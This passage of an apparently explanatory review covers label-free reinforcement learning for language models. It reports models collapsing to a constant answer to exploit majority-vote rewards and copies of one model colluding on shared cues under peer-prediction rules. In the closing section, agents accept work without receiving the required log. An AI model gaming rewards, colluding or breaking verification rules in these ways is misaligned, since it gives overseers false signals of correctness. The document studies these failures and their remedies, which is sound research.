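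On 919 older AIME problems, and at first on 12,000 MATH problems, accuracy stayed close to that of training with gold labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward and a measure of how far the model had moved from its original version both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text followed by 1, whereas Qwen2.5-3B had still shown its working. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH.

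Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize this reward by giving the same response to every input. It can also do so by always answering correctly, or by giving any other fixed answer to each question. They suggest that the model gives the same response to every input when this is easier than learning to solve the problems.

An easy answer can win votes on hard questions even if the model rarely gives it. Suppose that a model answers 0 on 5% of attempts and that all its other answers to a hard question differ from one another. Two zeros among 16 responses are then enough to win the vote, and at least two occur 19% of the time. When there are exactly two, GRPO gives each an advantage of about +2.6. On an easy question where 14 of 16 responses agree on the right answer, each of those 14 gets only +0.38. Training on hard questions can therefore strongly reinforce a rare answer,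 and an easy answer that wins the vote on many of them is reinforced each time.

The size of the training set matters too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it came to answer each problem nearly the same way every time, as the proposition predicts, but its accuracy did not collapse. They conjecture that training stopped once the model had settled on an answer to each problem. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's answers still vary, and giving the same answer to every question produces agreement on all of them.

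Other runs show the same gap between agreement and accuracy. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,100 DAPO problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached its maximum, while the reward in a run with gold labels rose gradually. The majority-vote model's responses became short, and the accuracy of its labels improved briefly before falling almost to zero. In Rahman and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the training reward of Llama-3.2-3B rose as its test accuracy fell. Only a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics improved reliably. Agreement also rises when a model is learning, so telling learning from collapse requires an independent measure of accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

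### If the agents could read one another

All these experiments rewarded independent samples from one model. The samples could not see one another, so they could agree only if the model tended to give the same answer each time. Agents in a discussion can also copy one another. If they all adopt whichever answer leads after the first round, they earn the full reward for agreement on the final answer, and the reward no longer pushes them toward giving the same answer to every question. This herding could therefore delay collusion. It also does less damage, because a group that votes independently and then adopts the majority's answer keeps the accuracy of that vote.

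How agents can collude depends on when the program measures agreement. If the reward covers every round, as the agreement reward in UDPO does, agents cannot make their first answers match by copying, because they have not seen each other's answers yet. They can still match from the first round by all giving the same fixed answer to every question.

Reading other agents' responses could also help an easy answer spread. A stray 0 among independent samples earns nothing unless 0 is already the most frequent answer, but in a discussion other agents can adopt it. Untrained agents sometimes abandon a correct answer for a confident wrong one. If an agent calculates 68.4 grams and then answers 0, another agent could point out the obvious contradiction. But a consensus reward discourages such objections, so agents that train together may learn not to raise them. An agent that doesn't train on this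 reward would be a more reliable critic.

There is little direct evidence from groups. MACA's accuracy did not collapse over three cycles of debate and training, but its labels stayed fixed between sets of debates, so a new habit of answering 0 would have earned nothing until the next set. Malenfant's agents found a shortcut to perfect team scores, but it came through rewritten prompts, and the team was scored on correct choices rather than agreement. Neither experiment trained debating agents against a majority label that kept changing, as it did when the single models collapsed. It is therefore unclear whether discussion would speed up or delay the collapse.

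### Safeguards against collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with gold labels, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled sample was enough to choose when to stop.

They also tried taking all the labels from the original model before training began. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as labels the model updated as it learned. A model that starts answering 0 can't change these fixed labels, so it earns no reward for that answer unless 0 was already the majority answer. But the labels also can't improve, so any mistakes in them remain.

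Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO, selecting problems either by the original model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by the size of the majority among its answers, which doesn't. Both versions went through the data three times without collapsing and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with gold labels. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to gain from a constant answer. They caution that longer training could still end in collapse.

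Co-rewarding, the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, takes its labels from outside the responses it rewards. In one version, another model rephrases every question, and the majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In a second version, a "teacher" supplies the labels. The teacher is a running average of the model's past weights that moves about 1% of the way toward the current model at each early step and hardly at all by the end. A third version combines the two by having the teacher answer the rephrased questions.

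The table shows accuracy on MATH500 after training on the DAPO problems:

| Labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Both | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Gold labels | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The slow teacher helped all three models, though the two Qwen models remained well below their results with gold labels. The majority-vote scores presumably come from before the collapse, because a model that always answered 0 would solve almost nothing. These scores therefore don't show the full benefit of stable training.

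Rephrasing alone kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may allow more varied rephrasing. A more basic limitation is that rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but not a model that answers 0 to everything. That answer is the same under any wording, so swapping labels between two versions of a question leaves the constant-answer equilibrium in place.

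The slow teacher makes this outcome harder to reach but doesn't rule it out either, because a model and a teacher that both always answer 0 would still agree perfectly. When the model first begins to answer 0, the teacher still votes for other answers, so answering 0 lowers the model's reward. A fixed teacher gave lower accuracy on MATH500, at 78.0% instead of 80.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 45.0% instead of 49.8% for Llama. Letting the labels improve slowly thus seems better than fixing them, although Shafayat and colleagues found little difference between fixed and constantly updated labels.

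Alongside their proof, Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose CoVo, a method that checks whether a response's reasoning leads to its answer. CoVo splits the response into steps and collects the different final answers from all the sampled responses. After each step, it calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer. A response earns a higher reward if its own answer is the most probable at most steps and no other answer overtakes it late in the reasoning. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the response's own answer was the most probable at 82% of steps when it was correct and at only 24% when it was wrong.

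In the sucrose example, the calculation should make 68.4 more probable than 0, so an answer of 0 would score badly. But CoVo can make this comparison only while some responses still give a different answer. If every response says 0, they all get the maximum score for consistency. On MATH500, CoVo performed almost the same as TTRL, with 68.2% against 67.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 78.4% against 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The stronger evidence for CoVo is that its rewards continued to identify correct answers during training, while those from majority voting became less accurate.

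Preparation before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B to imitate written solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. When the solutions included long, explicit reasoning, later training with a majority-vote reward improved the model's test accuracy. When the solutions left out that reasoning, the improvement largely disappeared. Training on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the imitation stage made the gains larger, but only when the solutions included explicit reasoning. A separate model graded the responses and rated the reasoning as supporting the final answer more often after this preparation. In the model that answered 0, the reasoning had stopped supporting the answer.

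## When wrong majorities cancel out and when they become permanent

Majority-vote rewards sometimes train a model about as well as gold labels, as TTRL did on MATH500, and sometimes produce a model that answers 0 to every question. Two analyses from late 2026 help explain the difference. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang study updates that combine hundreds of questions and find that the label errors largely cancel out. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues follow individual questions through training and find that a wrong majority can become permanent.

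### Adding up the errors in a batch

On a single question, a majority vote returns the model's most frequent answer. But an optimizer usually adds up the gradients from a batch of questions (the directions in which each question pushes the weights) before updating the weights once. When the majority answer is right, a majority-vote reward and a gold-label reward are identical, and so are their gradients. The two updates therefore differ only because of questions where the majority is wrong.

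Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − *β*) × gold update + misdirection

The number *β* measures *shrinkage*. If it is positive, the model moves less far in the gold direction, much as it would with a lower learning rate. *Misdirection* is the part at right angles to the gold update, and only this part changes the direction of training. Its length relative to the gold update, *R*, follows from

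*R*² = *ε* × (*s*err² / *s*gold²) × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*err) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*gold)

Here *B* is the number of questions in the batch and *ε* is the share with a wrong majority. The typical length of a question's gold gradient is *s*gold, and that of the misdirected error from one wrong label is *s*err. One *ρ* measures how much the gold gradients of different questions point the same way, and the other measures this for the errors. A value of 0 means they are unrelated.

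Unrelated errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows only with the square root of *B*. The gold gradients share a direction, and in large batches their sum grows in proportion to *B*. Suppose that 30% of majorities are wrong, that each error is as long as a gold gradient, and that *ρ*gold is 0.02, close to the value measured for one of the models:

| Questions in the batch | *R* if errors are unrelated (*ρ*err = 0) | *R* if errors share a direction (*ρ*err = 0.02) |
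|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

A large enough batch makes unrelated errors negligible, however many labels are wrong, but errors that share a direction leave a misdirection of at least 0.30 in this example at any batch size.

### Do real errors cancel?

To find out, Wilson and colleagues had five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters solve mathematics problems. They scored the same responses with both rewards and compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two gold updates from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. The researchers corrected for this by comparing updates from separate halves of the questions:

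corrected cosine = (majority vote with gold) / √(gold with gold × majority vote with majority vote)

For Qwen3-1.7B, this gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. The result is close to 1 for all five models, although the margin of error for Llama-3.1-8B extends down to 0.94.

A wrong label does little damage even to its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B, 76 of the questions in the comparison had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

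The most informative experiment corrupted gold labels deliberately. In one version, the researchers flipped the scores of randomly chosen responses. In the other, they flipped about the same number by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. These are the corrected cosines with the true gold update for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share of scores flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
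|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error. Random flips left the update's direction unchanged, while the length rule eventually turned it away from gold. But randomly flipping a share *ε* of the scores shrinks the average update to 1 − 2*ε* of its original size, so flipping 30% leaves only 40%. The flips also add noise.

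Majority voting's natural errors resembled the random flips. In Qwen3-4B, errors on different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.0004 or less, about the same as under a random reward. Gold gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong.

These comparisons cover only questions with both right and wrong responses, because the gold update is zero on the rest. For Qwen3-4B, that excluded 92 of 256 questions. Including them barely changed the corrected cosine, which was 0.985, but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. The part of the majority-vote update along the gold direction also grew, from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update. This increase must come mainly from questions the model never answered correctly, since a group of all-correct answers gives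 no signal under either reward.

Rewarding wrong answers can hardly teach the model correct mathematics, but it can teach the model to finish its responses. At the start of training, a third of Qwen3-4B's responses had no readable final answer, and both majority voting and gold labels give such responses zero reward. The two rewards may therefore produce similar updates partly because both push the model toward readable answers, as in MACA. If so, majority voting may match gold labels less closely once a model reliably finishes its responses.

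Similar updates did not lead to the same final model. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with gold labels. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with gold labels. The errors at different steps were also slightly aligned. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients, so a small common error builds up during training.

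### A race between two answers

Hwang and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same question. The model chose one of ten letters without writing any reasoning. At each step it sampled several letters, usually eight, and those that matched the most frequent one received the reward. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached a probability of 95%. In 1,792 cases they continued training after lock-in, and no other letter ever overtook the locked-in one.

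If two answers start out almost equally likely, chance decides which of them wins the first few votes. The reward then makes the winner more likely, so it wins more of the later votes. The outcome is usually settled long before either answer reaches 95%. If each answer's probability could be adjusted separately and the steps were small, the less likely of the two, the runner-up, would win with probability

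P(*Z* > gap / (*σ*√*η*))

*Z* is a standard normal variable, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities. The effective step size *η* combines the learning rate with how strongly the weights affect the gap. The constant *σ* measures the noise of the votes and is about 0.49 for two answers and eight votes. With these values, the runner-up's chances are:

| Starting probabilities | *η* = 0.1 | *η* = 0.01 |
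|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.5% | practically zero |

Smaller steps spread the decision over more votes, which favors the answer that starts ahead. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the leading answer is wrong and the runner-up is right, the right answer wins mainly through lucky votes, and drawing more votes makes that less likely. In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on such questions, the right answer won 19.2% of the time with four votes per step, 15.0% with eight and 11.8% with 32.

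### How shared weights move the boundary

In a real network, training can't adjust one answer without affecting the others. When the less popular answers lose votes, the update that makes them less likely also changes the probabilities of the two leaders. If one leader depends on many of the same weights as the losing answers, it falls with them. Hwang and colleagues call this effect *spillover*. It moves the boundary between starting points from which each leader tends to win, so that an exact tie is no longer an even race. The formula becomes

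P(*Z* > (gap + shift) / (*σ*√*η*))

where the noise constant *σ* now also includes the spillover's noise. The researchers calculate the shift before training from the starting probabilities and from measurements of how each answer's update would affect the others.

One of their constructed examples has three answers. With the third at about 20%, the boundary lies at a gap of 0.084. If the leaders start at 41% and 39%, the gap is 0.05, which is below the boundary, so the runner-up is more likely to win despite starting behind. At *η* = 0.01, the adjusted formula gives it a 76% chance of winning, compared with 14% without the shift.

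The researchers tested their predictions on MMLU-Pro, using 500 questions for each of three models. They trained a small set of added weights on one question at a time. Before training, they simulated each run on the assumption that the links between answers would stay as they were at the start. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the actual outcomes, using the starting gap, the highest probability and how evenly the probabilities were spread. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

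| Model | Simulation before training | Statistical model fitted to the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The simulation did better, even though nothing in it was fitted to the outcomes. The formula with the shift came within about 0.002 of the simulation's score on questions where a preliminary check found that only the two leaders could win. Without the shift, the formula did much worse.

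The predicted probabilities were more useful for ranking questions than for estimating exact odds. They were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger one. The researchers left out questions on which the model was nearly certain and evaluated only runs with an uncertain outcome, so these experiments don't show how often a model settles permanently on a wrong answer to ordinary questions.

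Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed something similar in models that write out their reasoning. They trained three models with TTRL on small sets of mathematics problems and tracked accuracy on each problem separately. Across AIME 2025 and MATH500, 21.6% of problems lost accuracy during training, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the overall improvement came from problems the models could already solve.

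The share of MATH500 problems that got worse varied widely by model, from 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Among Llama's problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Even so, Llama's accuracy on the whole test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Only 46.2% of the problems did not get worse, so the model must still have answered some of the degraded ones correctly part of the time, which means that not all of them had locked into a wrong answer.

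### Fresh questions, repeated questions and common errors

The cancellation and lock-in results come from very different kinds of training:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 256 | 1, or 2 to 64 in shared sets |
| Visits to each question | At most one | About 275 on average for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one question at a time |
| Response | Worked solution | One letter |

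With one question per step, no other question can offset a wrong majority. In the sets that shared weights, a question's own update made up 80% of the total push on the gap between its leading answers in sets of two, 24% in sets of 16 and 8% in sets of 64. Wilson and colleagues found a share of under 1% with 64 questions, but they measured changes in whole written solutions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In both cases, a question's own update has less influence on its outcome as the batch grows.

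Repeated visits to a question can restore its wrong majority's control over the answer. Suppose that the wrong majority pushes the model toward the same answer with strength 1 at every visit, while the other questions together push with strength 10 in a random direction each time. After one visit, the wrong majority's push is only a tenth as large as the random push. After 100 visits, it has added up to 100, and the random pushes have reached a typical total of 10 × √100 = 100. From then on, the wrong majority's push dominates unless the correct labels on other questions teach the model something that corrects the error.

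Repeated training on the same problems may help explain the difference in outcomes between the two studies. Wilson and colleagues tested their model on difficult MATH500 problems outside the training data. After 20 steps, 13 of 66 wrong majorities had become right and 3 of 68 right majorities had become wrong. Lin and colleagues returned to the same problems throughout training, and far more problems got worse than were newly learned. The studies also used different models and measures, so repetition may not be the only cause.

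However, adding questions isn't always safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a model in which each of *N* two-answer questions has some weights of its own and shares others with the rest. In each update, a question's own weights receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared weights receive the signal from all the questions. If half the questions lean toward "yes" and half toward "no", their effects on the shared weights cancel at first. But a slight random excess of "yes" makes "yes" more likely on every question, so "yes" wins more votes and the excess grows.

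The growth stops once the questions have become sufficiently certain of their own answers. With three samples per question, that happens when the preferred answer has a probability of about 79%. The more questions there are, the longer this takes, and the more time the common bias has to grow. The critical number of questions is approximately

*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*² × *G*)

where *δ* is the size of the initial random bias, *λ* is how strongly the common weights affect each question, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. In one set of simulations, each question's preferred answer began at 62%, and the critical number was about 536. Below it, each question settled on its own answer and accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. Above it, all the questions ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%.

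Ding also trained a small network to judge which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. The network often collapsed onto one answer, but never when its design prevented it from shifting all its answers in the same direction. When Ding added a common shift back, the collapse returned. The theory predicted individual cases less well, putting the chance of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of them.

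Language models show the same dependence on the number of questions. According to Ding, training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) was stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more, the models consistently learned to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues' runs fit this pattern.

A large supply of questions therefore makes each question's own wrong majority less important, but gives a bias shared across questions more time to spread. Wilson and colleagues measured only the start of this process, because their runs ended after 26 steps, while the collapses in earlier experiments took hundreds. The errors in those 26-step runs were almost unrelated within each step, but a small component persisted from step to step, and this kind of bias could grow in a longer run.

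Hwang and colleagues found that, even in small sets, questions trained together had the same winning letter more often than when they were trained separately. In sets of 64, the answer that started ahead won 68% of the time, compared with 83% in separate training.

### What this means for copies of one model

None of these experiments trained agents that discuss their answers, so any conclusion about groups of agents is an inference. Agents copied from one model can all make the same mistake on a particular question, or they can share a habit that causes similar mistakes on many questions.

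Adding more copies doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when there are two possible answers and a single response is right less than half the time, the majority of a very large sample is wrong. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

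Yet such mistakes need not spoil training. The votes that Wilson and colleagues studied already came from copies, in the sense that one model wrote all 16 responses to each question. Their wrong labels mostly canceled because the mistakes on different questions were unrelated. This suggests four cases for training on large batches of fresh questions:

| | Agents make different mistakes | Agents make the same mistake |
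|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on different questions are unrelated | The majority is usually right | The majority is often wrong, but the errors largely cancel across the batch |
| Mistakes on different questions share a direction | The agents can outvote one another's habits | The common habit wins the votes and training strengthens it |

If training repeats the same few questions, a mistake that all the copies make can become permanent even when it is unrelated to their other mistakes. Copies that share weights would also become stuck in a mistake together.

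Using different models as agents should make it less likely that they all make the same mistake, but it would not help with flaws they all share, such as a common misconception or a preference for long answers.

Discussion could also turn unrelated errors into shared ones. If agents tend to adopt the most confident response, the consensus would reward confidence on every question, much as the length rule rewarded short responses. Wilson and colleagues tested a related reward without discussion, which chose the answer backed by the most confidence rather than the most votes. Its corrected cosine with the gold update was 0.975, compared with 0.997 for an ordinary majority vote. The difference is small for a single update, but an error that points in the same direction every time could accumulate. A debate might therefore produce more accurate labels than a simple vote and still be worse for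 long training if its remaining errors have more in common.

MACA's similar results with majority labels and gold labels are compatible with cancellation, but they don't establish it, because nobody measured the directions of the updates. The age of the labels may also matter. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, after 20 steps, labels from the untrained model were right almost as often as labels from the current model (33% and 35%). But the untrained model's labels pushed the model only 63% as far in the gold update's direction as the gold update did, compared with 98% for current labels. MACA's labels stay fixed during each cycle of training, so they may become less useful in the same way.

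Researchers could test these ideas by scoring the same responses against gold labels, the majority answer before a debate, and the majority answer after it. If the errors in the resulting updates were more similar across questions with the post-debate answers than with the pre-debate ones, the debate would be creating the kind of error that larger batches can't remove.

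## Rewards designed to make agreement informative

A plain agreement reward is the same whether two agents match because both solved the problem or because both always answer A. *Peer prediction* instead rewards an agent according to how well its answers help predict another agent's. If the other agent always answers A, the first agent's answers cannot improve the prediction, so it receives no reward. Researchers originally developed such rules to pay people for reviews, image labels and other reports that were hard to check.

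### The determinant rule

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, introduced a rule that works with two agents and as few as four yes/no questions. It starts from a table of how often each pair of answers occurs. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and that two agents are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. Both answer "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, and the full table is:

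| | Second agent: yes | Second agent: no |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: yes | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First agent: no | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The determinant of this table is the product of the two matching entries minus the product of the other two:

0.41 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.16

If both agents always answer "yes", one entry is 1, the others are 0, and the determinant is 0. It is also 0 if both toss coins, because every entry is then 0.25.

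A program that has access only to the agents' answers has to work with counts. It splits the questions into two sets, counts the answer pairs in a table for each set, and uses the product of the two tables' determinants as the reward. With two questions per set, a determinant is +1 if the agents agree on "yes" once and on "no" once, −1 if they disagree on both questions in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. For the agents in the example, the probabilities of +1 and −1 are 2 × 0.41² = 0.336 and 2 × 0.09² = 0.016. Each determinant therefore averages 0.32, and the reward averages 0.32² = 0.10.

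An agent that distorts its answers shrinks the determinant. Reversing a random 20% of them, for example, multiplies it by 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.6. Kong uses this property to prove that no strategy has a higher expected payment than telling the truth, whatever the other agents do. The proof assumes that the questions are similar and that each agent uses one strategy throughout and does not communicate with the others. However, an agent that reverses all its answers earns as much as a truthful one, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. The payment therefore measures how informative the answers are, and someone has to check separately whether they are reversed.

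The constant-answer equilibrium also remains, although it now earns zero reward. If the other agent always answers "yes", an agent receives zero reward whatever it answers, so training gives it no incentive to change.

The incentive is also very weak on hard questions. For two agents that are right 60% of the time, the determinant is 0.01, and the average reward for four questions falls from 0.10 to 0.0004. An average this small would be hard to detect during training among the random rewards of +1 and −1. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that a later family of rules aims partly to give stronger incentives for effort.

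### A cue that both agents can see

Suppose both agents ignore the content of a question and answer "yes" whenever its first letter is in the first half of the alphabet. If this is true of half the questions, they both answer "yes" with probability 0.5 and both answer "no" with probability 0.5. The determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 × 0 = 0.25, the highest possible value for yes/no questions. The average reward for four questions is also 0.25, two and a half times what the honest agents received.

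The determinant also rises from 0.16 to 0.25 if the second agent reads the first one's answers and repeats them. A training program that used this rule in a debate would therefore have to score the answers agents give before they read one another's.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this problem extends beyond the determinant. In their example, students grade one another's essays and can see an essay's length or count its grammatical errors without reading it properly. If agents can see such a cue, no general rule based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest reporting earns the highest reward, because nothing in the reports distinguishes the cue from the information the rule is meant to collect.

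Copies of one model may respond to the same cue without communicating, for example by judging long solutions correct. The rule can then give higher payments to less accurate agents, even if they report honestly. Two copies that are right only 60% of the time but always make the same mistakes have a determinant of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for two agents that are right 90% of the time and make independent errors. Kong's proof that higher payments identify more accurate agents therefore assumes that errors are independent given the correct answer.

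Gao and colleagues suggest having a trusted grader check a random sample of reports and paying a constant amount for the rest. They prove that this requires fewer checks than adding trusted checks to any of the applicable peer-prediction rules they examined. The method works for people because they don't know which reports the grader will check. With GRPO, however, the model learns nothing from questions with a constant reward, so the method would amount to training on a small labeled dataset.

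### Three models that judge a fourth

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the determinant rule to language models. In its method, PEG, a generator answers a question and three discriminators separately judge whether the answer is correct. Each discriminator earns a determinant payment for each pairing of its judgments with another discriminator's judgments. An update rule then shifts its judgment probabilities toward higher payments without changing the model's weights. The experiments used ten rounds of updates on eight questions at a time, followed by a majority vote.

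The discriminators were three different models with 7 billion parameters. These are the accuracies on two sets of school science questions (ARC), MMLU and GPQA:

| Test | Best single discriminator before PEG | Vote before PEG | Best competing method | Vote after PEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
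| GPQA | 17.4% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Much of the gain over the initial vote came from the two weaker models catching up. On MMLU, one rose from 42.4% to 69.0% and the other from 46.2% to 68.7%, while the strongest rose from 62.7% to 68.2%. Since all three ended above the strongest model's starting accuracy, they must have done more than copy it. On GPQA, the final vote's accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing.

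It is unclear how much the determinant contributed. One competing method rewards agreement between the generator and a discriminator, but none rewards the three discriminators simply for agreeing with one another. Comparing against such a method would show whether the more complicated reward was necessary.

The theorems also rule out less collusion than they might seem to. Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators converge to what they call a unique truthful equilibrium. But when the others always answer "correct", a discriminator earns zero whatever it does, so always answering "correct" is also an equilibrium. The proof excludes this case by considering only strategies close to a truthful one. It also assumes independent errors, which the researchers justify by noting that the discriminators process their inputs separately. Separate processing prevents copying, but the discriminators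 can still make the same mistakes, and two of the three are Qwen models, one of them identical to the generator.

### Predicting another agent's text

The determinant rule needs a fixed set of possible answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free-form text by adding another language model, the "expert". The expert estimates the probability of one agent's response (the target), both with and without reading another agent's response (the source). The source then earns

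reward = log(probability of the target after reading the source) − log(probability of the target before)

If the source's response raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −0.69. Every agent takes both roles, and the expert never receives a gold label.

To test this as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

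A small expert can work better than a large one, because the source adds little when the expert can solve the problem itself. In a separate test, the scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They first assume that all agents and experts have the same prior beliefs, then show that honesty remains approximately optimal when those beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts. These results concern an agent that deceives alone, and they state that their theorems do not cover collusion.

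In experiments with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive agents scored lower than honest ones when they were in the minority, but higher when they made up at least half the group. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception. Even when most of the group was deceptive, an agent generally gained by switching to honesty on its own. The training experiment used one deceptive agent and three honest ones, so it did not test the method against a deceptive majority.

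*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to set payments for simulated crowd workers, with a statistical estimate in place of true labels. An honest majority matters here too, because the proof that the estimate converges requires most workers to report truthfully.

If all agents write the same irrelevant paragraph, a fixed expert may assign it a low probability at first and a very high one after reading a copy, so every agent would earn a high reward. An expert that had learned to predict the paragraph without a copy would give a reward of zero. Qiu and colleagues define a reward that could train the expert to predict better, but their experiments did not use it.

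### Paying for evidence

Agents can also agree without checking when they are rewarded for correct verdicts. In each episode of a ten-episode game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it has received the other's complete work log. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the agents can send only about 1,000, so they should always reject. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work.

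*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) explains why agents start breaking the rule. A correct verdict earns 10 points. Since the other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time, accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule is therefore usually marked wrong. In the base model, Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but both did so in 65% of all episodes.

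An obvious repair is to punish the acceptance of bad work more heavily. Suppose that a right verdict earns +1, a wrong rejection −1 and a wrong acceptance −(1 + *λ*). If the work is correct with probability *p*, rejecting without evidence pays better only when

*λ* > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

The necessary penalty rises steeply as the other agent gets better:

| Work is correct | Penalty *λ* must exceed |
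|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works early in training can become too small as the agents improve, but a very large one lets rare mistakes dominate the updates.

PROVE makes the reward depend on whether the evidence arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
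| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

An agent that hasn't seen the log always does better by rejecting, however reliable the other agent is. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than rejecting without evidence, so the agents still have a reason to send and read logs. A program checks whether at least 99% of the log's text appears in the messages, so the agents can't earn the reward just by claiming to have seen the log.

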